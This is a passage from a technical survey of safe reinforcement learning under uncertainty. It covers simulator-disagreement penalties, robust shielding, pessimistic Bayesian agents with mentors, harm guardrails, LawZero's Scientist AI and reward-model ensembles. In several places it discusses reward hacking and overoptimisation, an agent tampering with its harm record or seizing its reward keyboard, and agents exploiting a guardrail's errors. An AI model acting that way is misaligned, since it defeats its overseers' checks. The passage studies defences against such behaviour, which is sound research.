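D measures how far a simulator's predictions of the next state are from reality, averaged over the situations that arise when the policy runs in that simulator. The distance used is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. Suppose γ is 0.9, D is 1 cm and L is 0.001 per cm. The real cost can then exceed the simulated cost by up to 0.009. A policy with a simulated cost of 0.0117, Fast's average, could therefore have a real cost of up to 0.0207, just over the hospital's cap.

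Nobody can calculate D before deployment, because it depends on the real environment. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators:

v(s, a) = sum over the state's coordinates of the variance of the simulators' predictions

If three simulators predict that a braking robot will stop after 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, the variance is about 0.027. If they all predict 1.2 metres, it is zero. Training then works as follows:

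1. Sample a set of simulators with different physical settings, as in ordinary domain randomisation, and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to a second group of sampled simulators and calculate v from their predictions.
3. Record the cost of the step as c(s, a) + w × v(s, a), where w is a weight that the designers choose.
4. Pass the recorded runs to any standard algorithm for constrained problems.

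The policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree, unless it can afford the extra cost.

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the cap with a large enough penalty will also meet it in reality. Weighting the disagreement v by a suitable w makes the penalty large enough, with high probability, under several assumptions. The state space must be bounded, and small changes in the state must not cause sudden jumps in expected future cost. The simulators' predictions must always differ by some minimum amount, because if they all agreed, no weight could turn v into a useful penalty. Reality must also be close to the mixture of simulators, as measured by relative entropy. If a slip is possible on the real ramp but impossible in every simulator, that measure is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof therefore covers somewhat inaccurate simulators, but not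 a set that leaves out slippery ramps altogether.

The penalty can also be high where the simulators are accurate, because each simulator draws its next state at random and v includes that randomness as well as the disagreement between simulators. In the example with two actions, v is about 0.25 for both, so it doesn't show which is riskier and only tightens the cap.

SPiDR met the cap in all six simulated tasks on which As and colleagues tested it, while plain domain randomisation met it in none. In each task, the test environment differed from the training simulators. In the car-racing task, the training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the cap.

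They then tested the policies on two real robots. One was a remote-controlled race car, which incurred costs for leaving the track area and for collisions in proportion to its kinetic energy. The other was a four-legged Unitree Go1, which incurred a cost at each step when any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1, with five random seeds. SPiDR stayed within the cap on both robots, whereas domain randomisation met it in simulation but far exceeded it on the real robots. SPiDR also drove the car better, because its slower policies didn't overshoot the target. On the Go1, it completed every trial. RAMU, a competing robust method, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though it had trained on a single simulator without randomisation.

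Simpler fixes did not keep the car under the cap. Domain randomisation still broke the cap in a simulated test after As and colleagues widened the range of simulated throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Training with a stricter cap brought the real car closer to the original cap, but not under it. When the training cap was zero, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met it. SPiDR's penalty depends on the situation, so it can leave the robot free to act where the simulators' predictions agree. The penalty also takes little computation. Eight simulators in the second group were enough to keep the policies safe in three tasks, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

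The weak point is the choice of the penalty weight w. As et al. recommend considering weights that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, starting on the real robot with the largest of these, and lowering it until the real cost is close to the cap. Only the first deployment is made without real-world data, and it is safe only if the designers' initial guess was high enough. A weight that is too high can make the robot avoid places that are safe but hard to simulate, or leave no policy that meets the cap. The safety theorem assumes that at least one policy meets it.

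### Enforcing the limit in every plausible model

An average penalty can still let a policy exceed the cap in one of the simulators. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the policy to meet a slightly tighter cap in each sampled model. The algorithm samples these models from a posterior that it updates as the robot collects real data, so the restrictions loosen over time.

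The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to reality, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates in the state. Suppose a sample has a 10% chance of being close enough in each coordinate. For 99% confidence, the designers need 44 samples for one coordinate and 4.6 million for six. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They also assume that the designers start with a policy that is safe in every model their prior knowledge allows. In the hospital, Idle qualifies, but it collects no data about ramps.

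The June 2026 work on robust shielding checks the agent's choices while it acts. A shield is a program that blocks choices that could break a safety rule, both during training and afterwards. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limits the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule, and it treats that limit as a budget:

1. From sampled transitions, the designers calculate an interval for each transition probability, so that all the intervals together contain the true values with 95% confidence.
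2. For each state, they calculate the smallest probability of breaking the rule that the agent can guarantee from there, assuming the worst values in the intervals.
3. The agent starts with the permitted probability as its budget. With each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, which must be at least the minimum from step 2.
4. The shield allows the choice only if the expected next budget, under the worst values in the intervals, is no more than the current one.

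Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.02 and an action leads either to a ramp, where the minimum is 0.05, or to a corridor, where it is 0.001. If the chance of reaching the ramp is at most 0.3, the worst-case expectation is 0.0157 and the shield allows the action. If the chance could be as high as 0.5, the expectation is 0.0255, so the shield allows the action only if the robot chooses randomly between it and a safer one.

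The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues permits every policy that is safe in all the environments in the set, provided that the designers calculate the minimum probabilities exactly. It blocks a policy that is safe in the real environment but unsafe in at least one other, so it is cautious when data are scarce.

The intervals account for unobserved events more carefully than Iyengar's region did. After 100 crossings of a ramp without a slip, a 95% interval for the probability of a slip still extends to 3.6%. If any slip breaks the rule and the permitted probability of breaking it is 2%, a robot that must cross the ramp needs 183 crossings without a slip before the shield can permit it to cross. A shield for a whole building needs more crossings, because all its intervals must hold at once.

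In the experiments, the researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state of several small games and a media-streaming task. With too few samples, they sometimes could not build a shield, because no policy was safe in every environment in the set. With slightly more, the agents were safe but earned little reward. Agents using an earlier kind of shield, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, often earned more on small samples but frequently broke the safety limit.

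The samples in these experiments came from a simulator that matched the test environment exactly. If a hospital's designers sampled from a simulator whose ramps had too much grip, more samples would narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities, and the shield would let the robot drive onto the real ramp.

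## Cautious Bayesian agents and checks on each action

A shield needs a list of states and an interval for every transition probability. In an open-ended setting, an agent may never be in the same situation twice, so nobody can write such a list. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need one. The agent starts with a prior over world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. The posterior determines which world-models the agent considers, and it plans for the worst of those.

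### A worst case over the most probable models

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates its posterior with Bayes' rule and ranks the world-models by probability.
2. It keeps the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest return over those models is highest. This lowest return is the pessimistic value.
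4. It either follows that policy or lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

With the hospital designers' probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a β of 0.85 keeps only world A, and the robot chooses Fast. A β of 0.95 keeps A and B, where Careful guarantees 70. A β of 0.99 keeps all three worlds, and the robot stays in its dock. The rule discards the least probable worlds first, however much harm the robot could do in them.

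Planning for the worst case discourages an agent from trying anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it what works. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one world-model from its posterior and one policy from a second posterior over how the mentor behaves. It defers if that policy's return in that world exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the pessimistic value is 0.3, the sampled policy's return is 0.8, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.25. If the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, that probability falls to 0.05. The agent also defers whenever no policy has a pessimistic value above zero.

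Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's real policy both have positive prior probability, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Their proofs don't show how long either result takes to hold. In environments this general, an agent can fall into a trap it cannot leave, which rules out any general bound on its regret.

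The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5. At any β, the pessimistic agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whereas a perfect imitator would keep flipping the coin. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with a β of 0.99 should exploit any pattern that its observations make 99% certain, and they suspect that people often miss such patterns.

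### Events that have never happened

Their main safety result covers dangers that the designers have not thought of. For an event such as the robot driving onto a ramp for the first time, the true world-model has a hypothetical twin that is identical until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. While the robot stays off ramps, the two models give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their posterior probabilities fixed. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the set, driving onto a ramp has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent will do something else or defer to the mentor.

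The robot lacks data about ramps, which left the averaging rule dependent on a guess. Here, that same lack of data protects the patients, because nothing the robot observes on level floors can rule out the twin.

The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (prior probability of the twin)

Suppose the true model has a prior probability of one in a thousand and its twin has a prior probability of one in a million. For 99% confidence, β must be at least 0.99999999. β can be lower if the mentor acts first. If the mentor's experience raises the true model's probability to 0.5 without causing the event, the twin's probability rises proportionally to 0.0005, and a β of 0.999995 is enough.

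The theorem requires that some program could recognise the event within the time and memory limits that define the set of world-models. The designers don't have to write that program or know that the danger exists. The mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger either, as long as it never causes the event.

A sufficiently pessimistic robot also avoids harmless unprecedented events, so if it has never used a lift, it will wait for its mentor to use one first. The protection against an event ends once the event has happened. If the mentor drives onto a dry ramp and still earns a reward, that refutes the twin. Driving onto a wet ramp would still be unprecedented, but a prior that favours simple models will probably give less weight to the twin for that narrower event. Protection against it therefore requires a higher β.

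Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical to compute only when the set of world-models is very simple. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design by getting caution from ordinary averaging. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 99 and the agent expects a reward of 0.9 per step. A new scheme that would otherwise yield 1 per step is worth trying only if its chance of yielding −99 per step is below one in a thousand.

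The mentor takes over if the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. The mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for a period that grows with the logarithm of t. With a discount factor of 0.9, these random periods would take up about 19% of steps around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth.

In return, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, among the first T steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best of its mentors grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The agent is still a mathematical idealisation, and both designs need a mentor that designers can trust. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) drops the mentor and instead lets the agent abstain from acting.

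### Bounding the harm from one action

A guardrail is a separate check that can be added to an agent of any design. It estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study guardrails in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, with a probability that depends on the candidate environment, which they call a theory.

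Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates can understate the danger if the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a likely one. They therefore look for the most alarming theory that is still plausible, and they define "plausible" in two ways.

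The simpler definition is for data that consist of independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest value of

P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability. The proof is short. Eventually the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so any other theory with a larger product must give a higher probability of harm. Nobody knows in advance how much data is enough.

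This proof requires a countable set of theories that includes the true one with positive prior probability. It also requires every pair of theories to predict different distributions of observations. Worlds A, B and C predict the same distribution of observations on level floors, so if C is the true world, no amount of data from those floors will make it the most probable.

An agent's data usually aren't independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory can then remain permanently less probable than a false one. Suppose two theories start out equally likely and differ only in their predictions for the first observation. The false theory gives a particular outcome probability 1, and the true theory gives it 0.05. If that outcome occurs, the true theory's probability drops from 0.5 to about 0.048 and stays there.

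The general version therefore keeps several theories. It sorts them from most to least probable and keeps each theory that satisfies

P(theory | data) ≥ α × (total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it)

The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the retained set. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

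The hospital robot's accident rates in the three worlds can serve as the probabilities of harm. World A always stays in the set. World B has a weight of 0.08, out of 0.98 for A and B together, so it stays if α is at most about 0.082. World C stays if α is at most 0.02.

| Check | Worlds that determine the estimate | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | A, B and C, weighted | 0.0117 | 0.0016 |
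| Largest product | C | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| General version, α = 0.10 | A | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| General version, α = 0.05 | A and B | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| General version, α = 0.01 | A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With the hospital's cap of 0.02, the largest-product check and the general version with α = 0.01 block both policies, while the other checks allow both. At α = 0.05, the estimate for Fast is lower than the posterior average, because the average still includes the improbable world where Fast is most dangerous. A worst case over plausible theories can therefore be less cautious than an average.

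For the set to include the true world with 95% confidence, even if that world is C, α would have to be below 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. All three worlds would then stay in the set, and the guardrail would keep the robot in its dock however long the designers collected data on level floors.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Each arm has 10 yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and its average reward is the number of its features on a hidden list. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely.

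If any single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise an episode lasts at most 25 steps. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. This imitates a conflict between a company's profits and safety.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes at each of several settings. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The largest-product check was about as conservative as the general version with a low α, although the assumptions of its proof don't hold in this test.

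This comparison favors averaging, because the experimenters drew each hidden list from the same distribution the agent used as its prior. When the prior is right, the posterior average is the correct probability of harm given what the agent knows. Concentrating on the most alarming plausible theory should help most when the prior is wrong, a case the experiment didn't test.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of dying. Limiting the risk over a whole episode to 10% would require a threshold of about 0.4% per action, or a risk budget that the agent uses up as it acts, as in robust shielding.

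The theorem guarantees little at the settings that let the agent act freely. Each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test in which the agent chose arms at random, the estimates at larger values of α were high enough much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. For actions with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

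### When the assumptions fail

All of these guarantees require the truth to have positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. In their example, an agent watches repeated flips of a fair coin but considers only two theories, such as that the coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Its posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

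Designers can reduce this risk by including more theories. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set large enough to contain practically any environment that a computer could simulate. But a larger set spreads the prior over many more theories, which leaves less for the true one. To keep the same confidence, the designers need a β closer to 1 or an α closer to 0, which makes the agent more cautious.

They also have to compute the posterior. This is easy with 1,024 theories, but a realistic system would require approximation, and working out which theories to keep is harder still. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities. The network would make mistakes, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

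Existing language models may be unreliable estimators. A model's probabilities are consistent only if its overall chance of harm equals the average of the chances under each possible explanation, weighted by how probable each explanation is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether frontier models satisfy this rule, and notes that earlier work found them breaking even simpler rules of probability. Suppose a model directly estimates Fast's accident rate at 0.001, but its answers about the three worlds imply a rate of 0.0117. With a cap of 0.005, the guardrail would allow Fast if the model were asked for the rate directly, and block it if the model were asked about each world.

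Finally, someone has to define harm and record when it happens, and an agent could tamper with the record to hide harm. As long as the record is accurate, the data fit two theories equally well: that they track actual harm, and that they track whatever is recorded as harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the actual-harm theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Cohen and Hutter make a similar informal argument about an agent that might seize the keyboard its operators use to enter its rewards. If the agent still thinks its reward may depend on whether the operators are satisfied, seizing the keyboard has a low pessimistic value.

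Even an exact definition may not allow perfect enforcement. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guardrail can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not show how often such mistakes would happen in practice.

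### Guaranteed-safe AI and the Scientist AI

These guardrails are part of a research programme called guaranteed-safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe such a system as having a world model of how the environment may respond, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy meets the specification. In the guardrails, the posterior over theories is the world model, the harm event is the specification, and the comparison with the threshold is the verifier. The guarantee can be probabilistic, or hold only in the limit of unlimited data. Bengio and colleagues say it remains an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme for powerful AI systems.

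LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing a predictor called the Scientist AI that could act as the verifier. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the safety case for it. The Scientist AI learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements about the world. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

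Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. This check uses an estimate of the posterior average rather than the most alarming plausible theory. Because log-odds respond to relative changes in small risks, a threshold of 1 would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, but would allow one that raised it from 10% to 20%.

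The central theorem is about training. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a predictor causes serious harm only if it misjudges 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If each error has a probability of 1% and the errors are independent, the probability of making all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. Errors with a common cause would be far more likely to occur together. The theorem doesn't assume independence. However, nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

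The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates. If the data contain nothing about slippery ramps, a predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still underestimate how dangerous they are. The proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues doesn't cover that possibility, and they have to assume separately that the risks from many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable total.

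LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using the predictor to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Bengio said he believes the predictor could also become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that reliable in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

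## When the reward function is also uncertain

A guardrail works only if someone has defined harm correctly, and minimax regret training works only if the reward is correct in the rare environments where the goals conflict. Designers can't always guarantee either. Suppose the hospital has a sterile corridor that the designers never thought about. In one candidate environment, a robot that drives through it does no harm, and in another it ruins an operation. The floors, doors and people behave identically in both environments, which differ only in what the hospital wants.

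More simulation cannot resolve this uncertainty, because a simulator takes each reward from the function that the designers wrote. A million simulated trips through the corridor would return the same number every time, possibly a zero that nobody chose. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the written reward itself.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that crosses open ground to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt. After deployment the robot meets lava, and the reward has no penalty for lava, so the robot drives into it.

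The designer presumably chose that reward because it produced good behaviour in the training environment. It is therefore evidence about what she wants there, but not about terrain that the training environment lacked. To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write each reward as a weighted sum w · φ, where φ counts features of the robot's path, such as steps on grass, and w gives the value of each feature. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts when the robot follows the written reward in training. The posterior over the true weights is then

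P(w | written reward) is proportional to P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would require a separate plan for each reward, so the researchers approximate it. One method uses a sample of possible rewards. Another treats the robot's training behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert and infers the reward from them.

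No training path contains lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step on dirt and gains 20 for reaching the target. A short route has four steps on dirt and one on lava, and a long route has nine steps on dirt. The robot treats three values for a step on lava as equally likely.

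| Route | Lava = −30 | Lava = 0 (as written) | Lava = +30 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −14 | 16 | 46 | 16 | −14 |
| Long | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Averaging selects the short route, as does the written reward. In a known environment where the robot learns nothing more about the reward, maximising the average return is the same as planning with the average reward, so the spread between −30 and +30 has no effect. The worst-case rule selects the long route and would do so even if the strange terrain were gold, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

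The same method can protect against a misleading sensor. In a second test, two sensors always identified the same squares as the target during training. After deployment, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

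In both tests the robot had a ready-made feature for each kind of terrain. The researchers then replaced these features with 50 raw measurements per square. When the designer fitted her reward directly to those measurements, the robot still largely avoided lava. It did worse when she first built a classifier for dirt, grass and target and based her reward on its labels. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had more difficulty finding weights that explained the training behaviour and estimating their uncertainty.

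The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot sensed terrain only as red, green and blue values, a reward that is a weighted sum of the three probably couldn't express what the designer wants.

### Where to put zero

In the lava example, the candidate rewards differ only on lava, so their returns are easy to compare. In general, returns under different rewards are not easy to compare. Suppose route X earns 10 under one reward and 1 under another, while route Y earns 4 and 3. The worst-case rule selects Y, which guarantees 3. Adding 5 to every return under the second reward doesn't change the preferences it represents, since Y still earns 2 more than X. But X now guarantees 6 and Y only 4, so the rule selects X.

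The hospital's worlds A, B and C don't raise this problem because one reward function covers all three. When the rewards differ, the designers have to choose a reference point at which they all equal zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

- The robot's starting state. If the rewards disagree strongly about everything else, the robot stays where it is.
- The average features of the training behaviour. The robot then tends to repeat what it did in training.
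- A measure of how much reward is available across all possible paths, so that the robot looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every reward.

The second option worked best in their tests, and they suspect this was because the robot could usually find a path much like those in training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

They also compared taking the worst reward for a whole path with taking the worst reward at each step. The per-step version is more conservative because, like a rectangular set, it allows combinations that no single candidate contains. It was also much more reliable with a limited sample of rewards. To avoid two kinds of dangerous terrain, the per-step version needed each kind to be penalised by at least one sampled reward, whereas the whole-path version needed a single reward that penalised both.

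Fixing each reward's zero point still leaves its units undetermined. In the original example, averaging and minimax regret both select X if the two rewards are equally likely. Adding a constant to one reward doesn't change that, but multiplying the second reward by 10 makes both select Y, which then has the higher average (17 against 10) and the smaller maximum regret (6 against 20). An agent that follows one reward behaves the same whatever the reward's units, so observing its behaviour cannot show how much weight that reward should have against another.

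### Mixing the average and the tail

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar may be of little use. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) therefore uses a mix of average return and CVaR. This is the soft-robust score, applied to uncertain rewards instead of uncertain transitions.

Knowing the transitions makes the problem much easier than the NP-hard version, in which they are uncertain. The planner can use linear programming, an efficient standard method, to choose how often the policy collects each reward, without assuming a rectangular set. Given a sample of rewards, solving a problem with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. Obtaining the sample can take much longer, because the usual method solves a planning problem for every reward it considers.

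One test concerned when a factory should replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacement had a fairly predictable cost, while neglect usually cost little but was occasionally ruinous. A policy optimized only for average return never replaced anything. One optimized only for the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled rewards always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier. Policies that gave weight to both objectives gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail.

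A second test used a grid of white and red squares with unknown costs. The agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white squares but started from a different part of the grid. Brown and colleagues scored policies either by their return or by their return minus the demonstrator's. With all the weight on the tail, the agent cut through a red square under the first score and avoided red squares under the second.

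For example, suppose the demonstrator crossed eight white squares, and the agent can do the same or take a shortcut across two white squares and one red square. In one candidate reward function, each white square gives a reward of −0.6 and each red square −0.8. In the other, each white square gives −0.1 and each red square −1.

| Route | First reward | Second reward | Worst return | Worst margin over the demonstrator |
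|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight white | −4.8 | −0.8 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Short cut | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

If plans are judged by return, the main danger is that every square carries a large penalty, so the short cut is safer. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes that shared penalty, and the main danger is then that red squares are much worse than white ones. Neither answer is wrong, but the second measure better suits a designer who wants the agent to be wary of unvisited terrain.

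Brown and colleagues set the units by scaling every set of weights to the same length, as earlier researchers had done. This makes the rewards comparable by convention, but it doesn't establish whether a mistake under one reward matters as much as a mistake under another. The version that subtracts the demonstrator's return beat two earlier methods on both average return and CVaR, one that planned for the worst reward and one that ignored risk.

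*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a 2021 successor, lists other sources for the distribution over rewards, including inverse reward design and people's preferences between demonstrations.

### Reward models that disagree

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler alternative, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

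Either way, the search tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. After a point, scores keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. A common defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. Suppose four of five models give one answer a score of 4 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give a second answer 2.

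| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 2 | First |
| Minimum | −2 | 2 | Second |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.08 | 2 | Second |

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They labelled the training data with a large reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

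In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did noticeably lower quality.

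Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the three rules are related. They imagine an adversary that can shift probability towards the lower scores but pays β times the relative entropy for doing so. The resulting score is

−β × ln(average of exp(−score / β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. The first answer above scores 2.09 at β = 5 and −0.40 at β = 1, so the choice switches between those two values of β. The variance penalty matches this formula exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution, but otherwise it can be too large. With a weight of 1 on the variance, the first answer scores −2.96, which is lower than all five models' scores for it. Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

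### Models trained only on comparisons

The problem of the zero point returns here. A standard reward model r learns from comparisons, using the rule

P(answer 2 preferred to answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(answer 1) − r(answer 2)))

Only the difference between scores matters, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. If one member of an ensemble scores every answer to a prompt 10 points below the others, it will usually supply the minimum for every answer, and the other members will have no influence.

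Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes minimums and medians meaningless. They add a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Even with this penalty, the minimum generally did worse than the mean in their experiments, which, unlike those of Coste and colleagues, used human preferences.

How the ensemble members differed mattered more. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models. In a summarisation task, they used a larger reward model to judge how often best-of-n sampling produced a better summary than the original model. It did so 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

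Some errors remained even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. In one set of human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with few claims contains few mistakes. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the errors did not show up in either the minimum or the variance of the rewards.

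Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by the whole ensemble cannot be detected from the scores alone. Suppose each model adds 1 point to any answer formatted as a list. The scores would be identical if lists really were 1 point better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Developers need outside evidence of quality, such as a program that checks answers exactly. One noisy outside judge isn't enough for a reliable measurement, because its mistakes look the same as a shared error in the ensemble. Two outside judges with independent errors avoid this problem.

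Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, the error in their mean score is as large as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7, and even a thousand are worth less than 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much quality is lost by choosing the highest-scoring of K answers instead of the best. For errors without heavy tails, the bound grows with the square root of ln K, so it doubles when K goes from 10 to 10,000.

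### Penalising distance from the data

Disagreement between models is one sign that a score is unreliable. Another is an answer unlike those the reward model scores accurately. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward.

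The test used a 3-billion-parameter language model that generated 512 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each rule selected a correct answer.

| Selection rule | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
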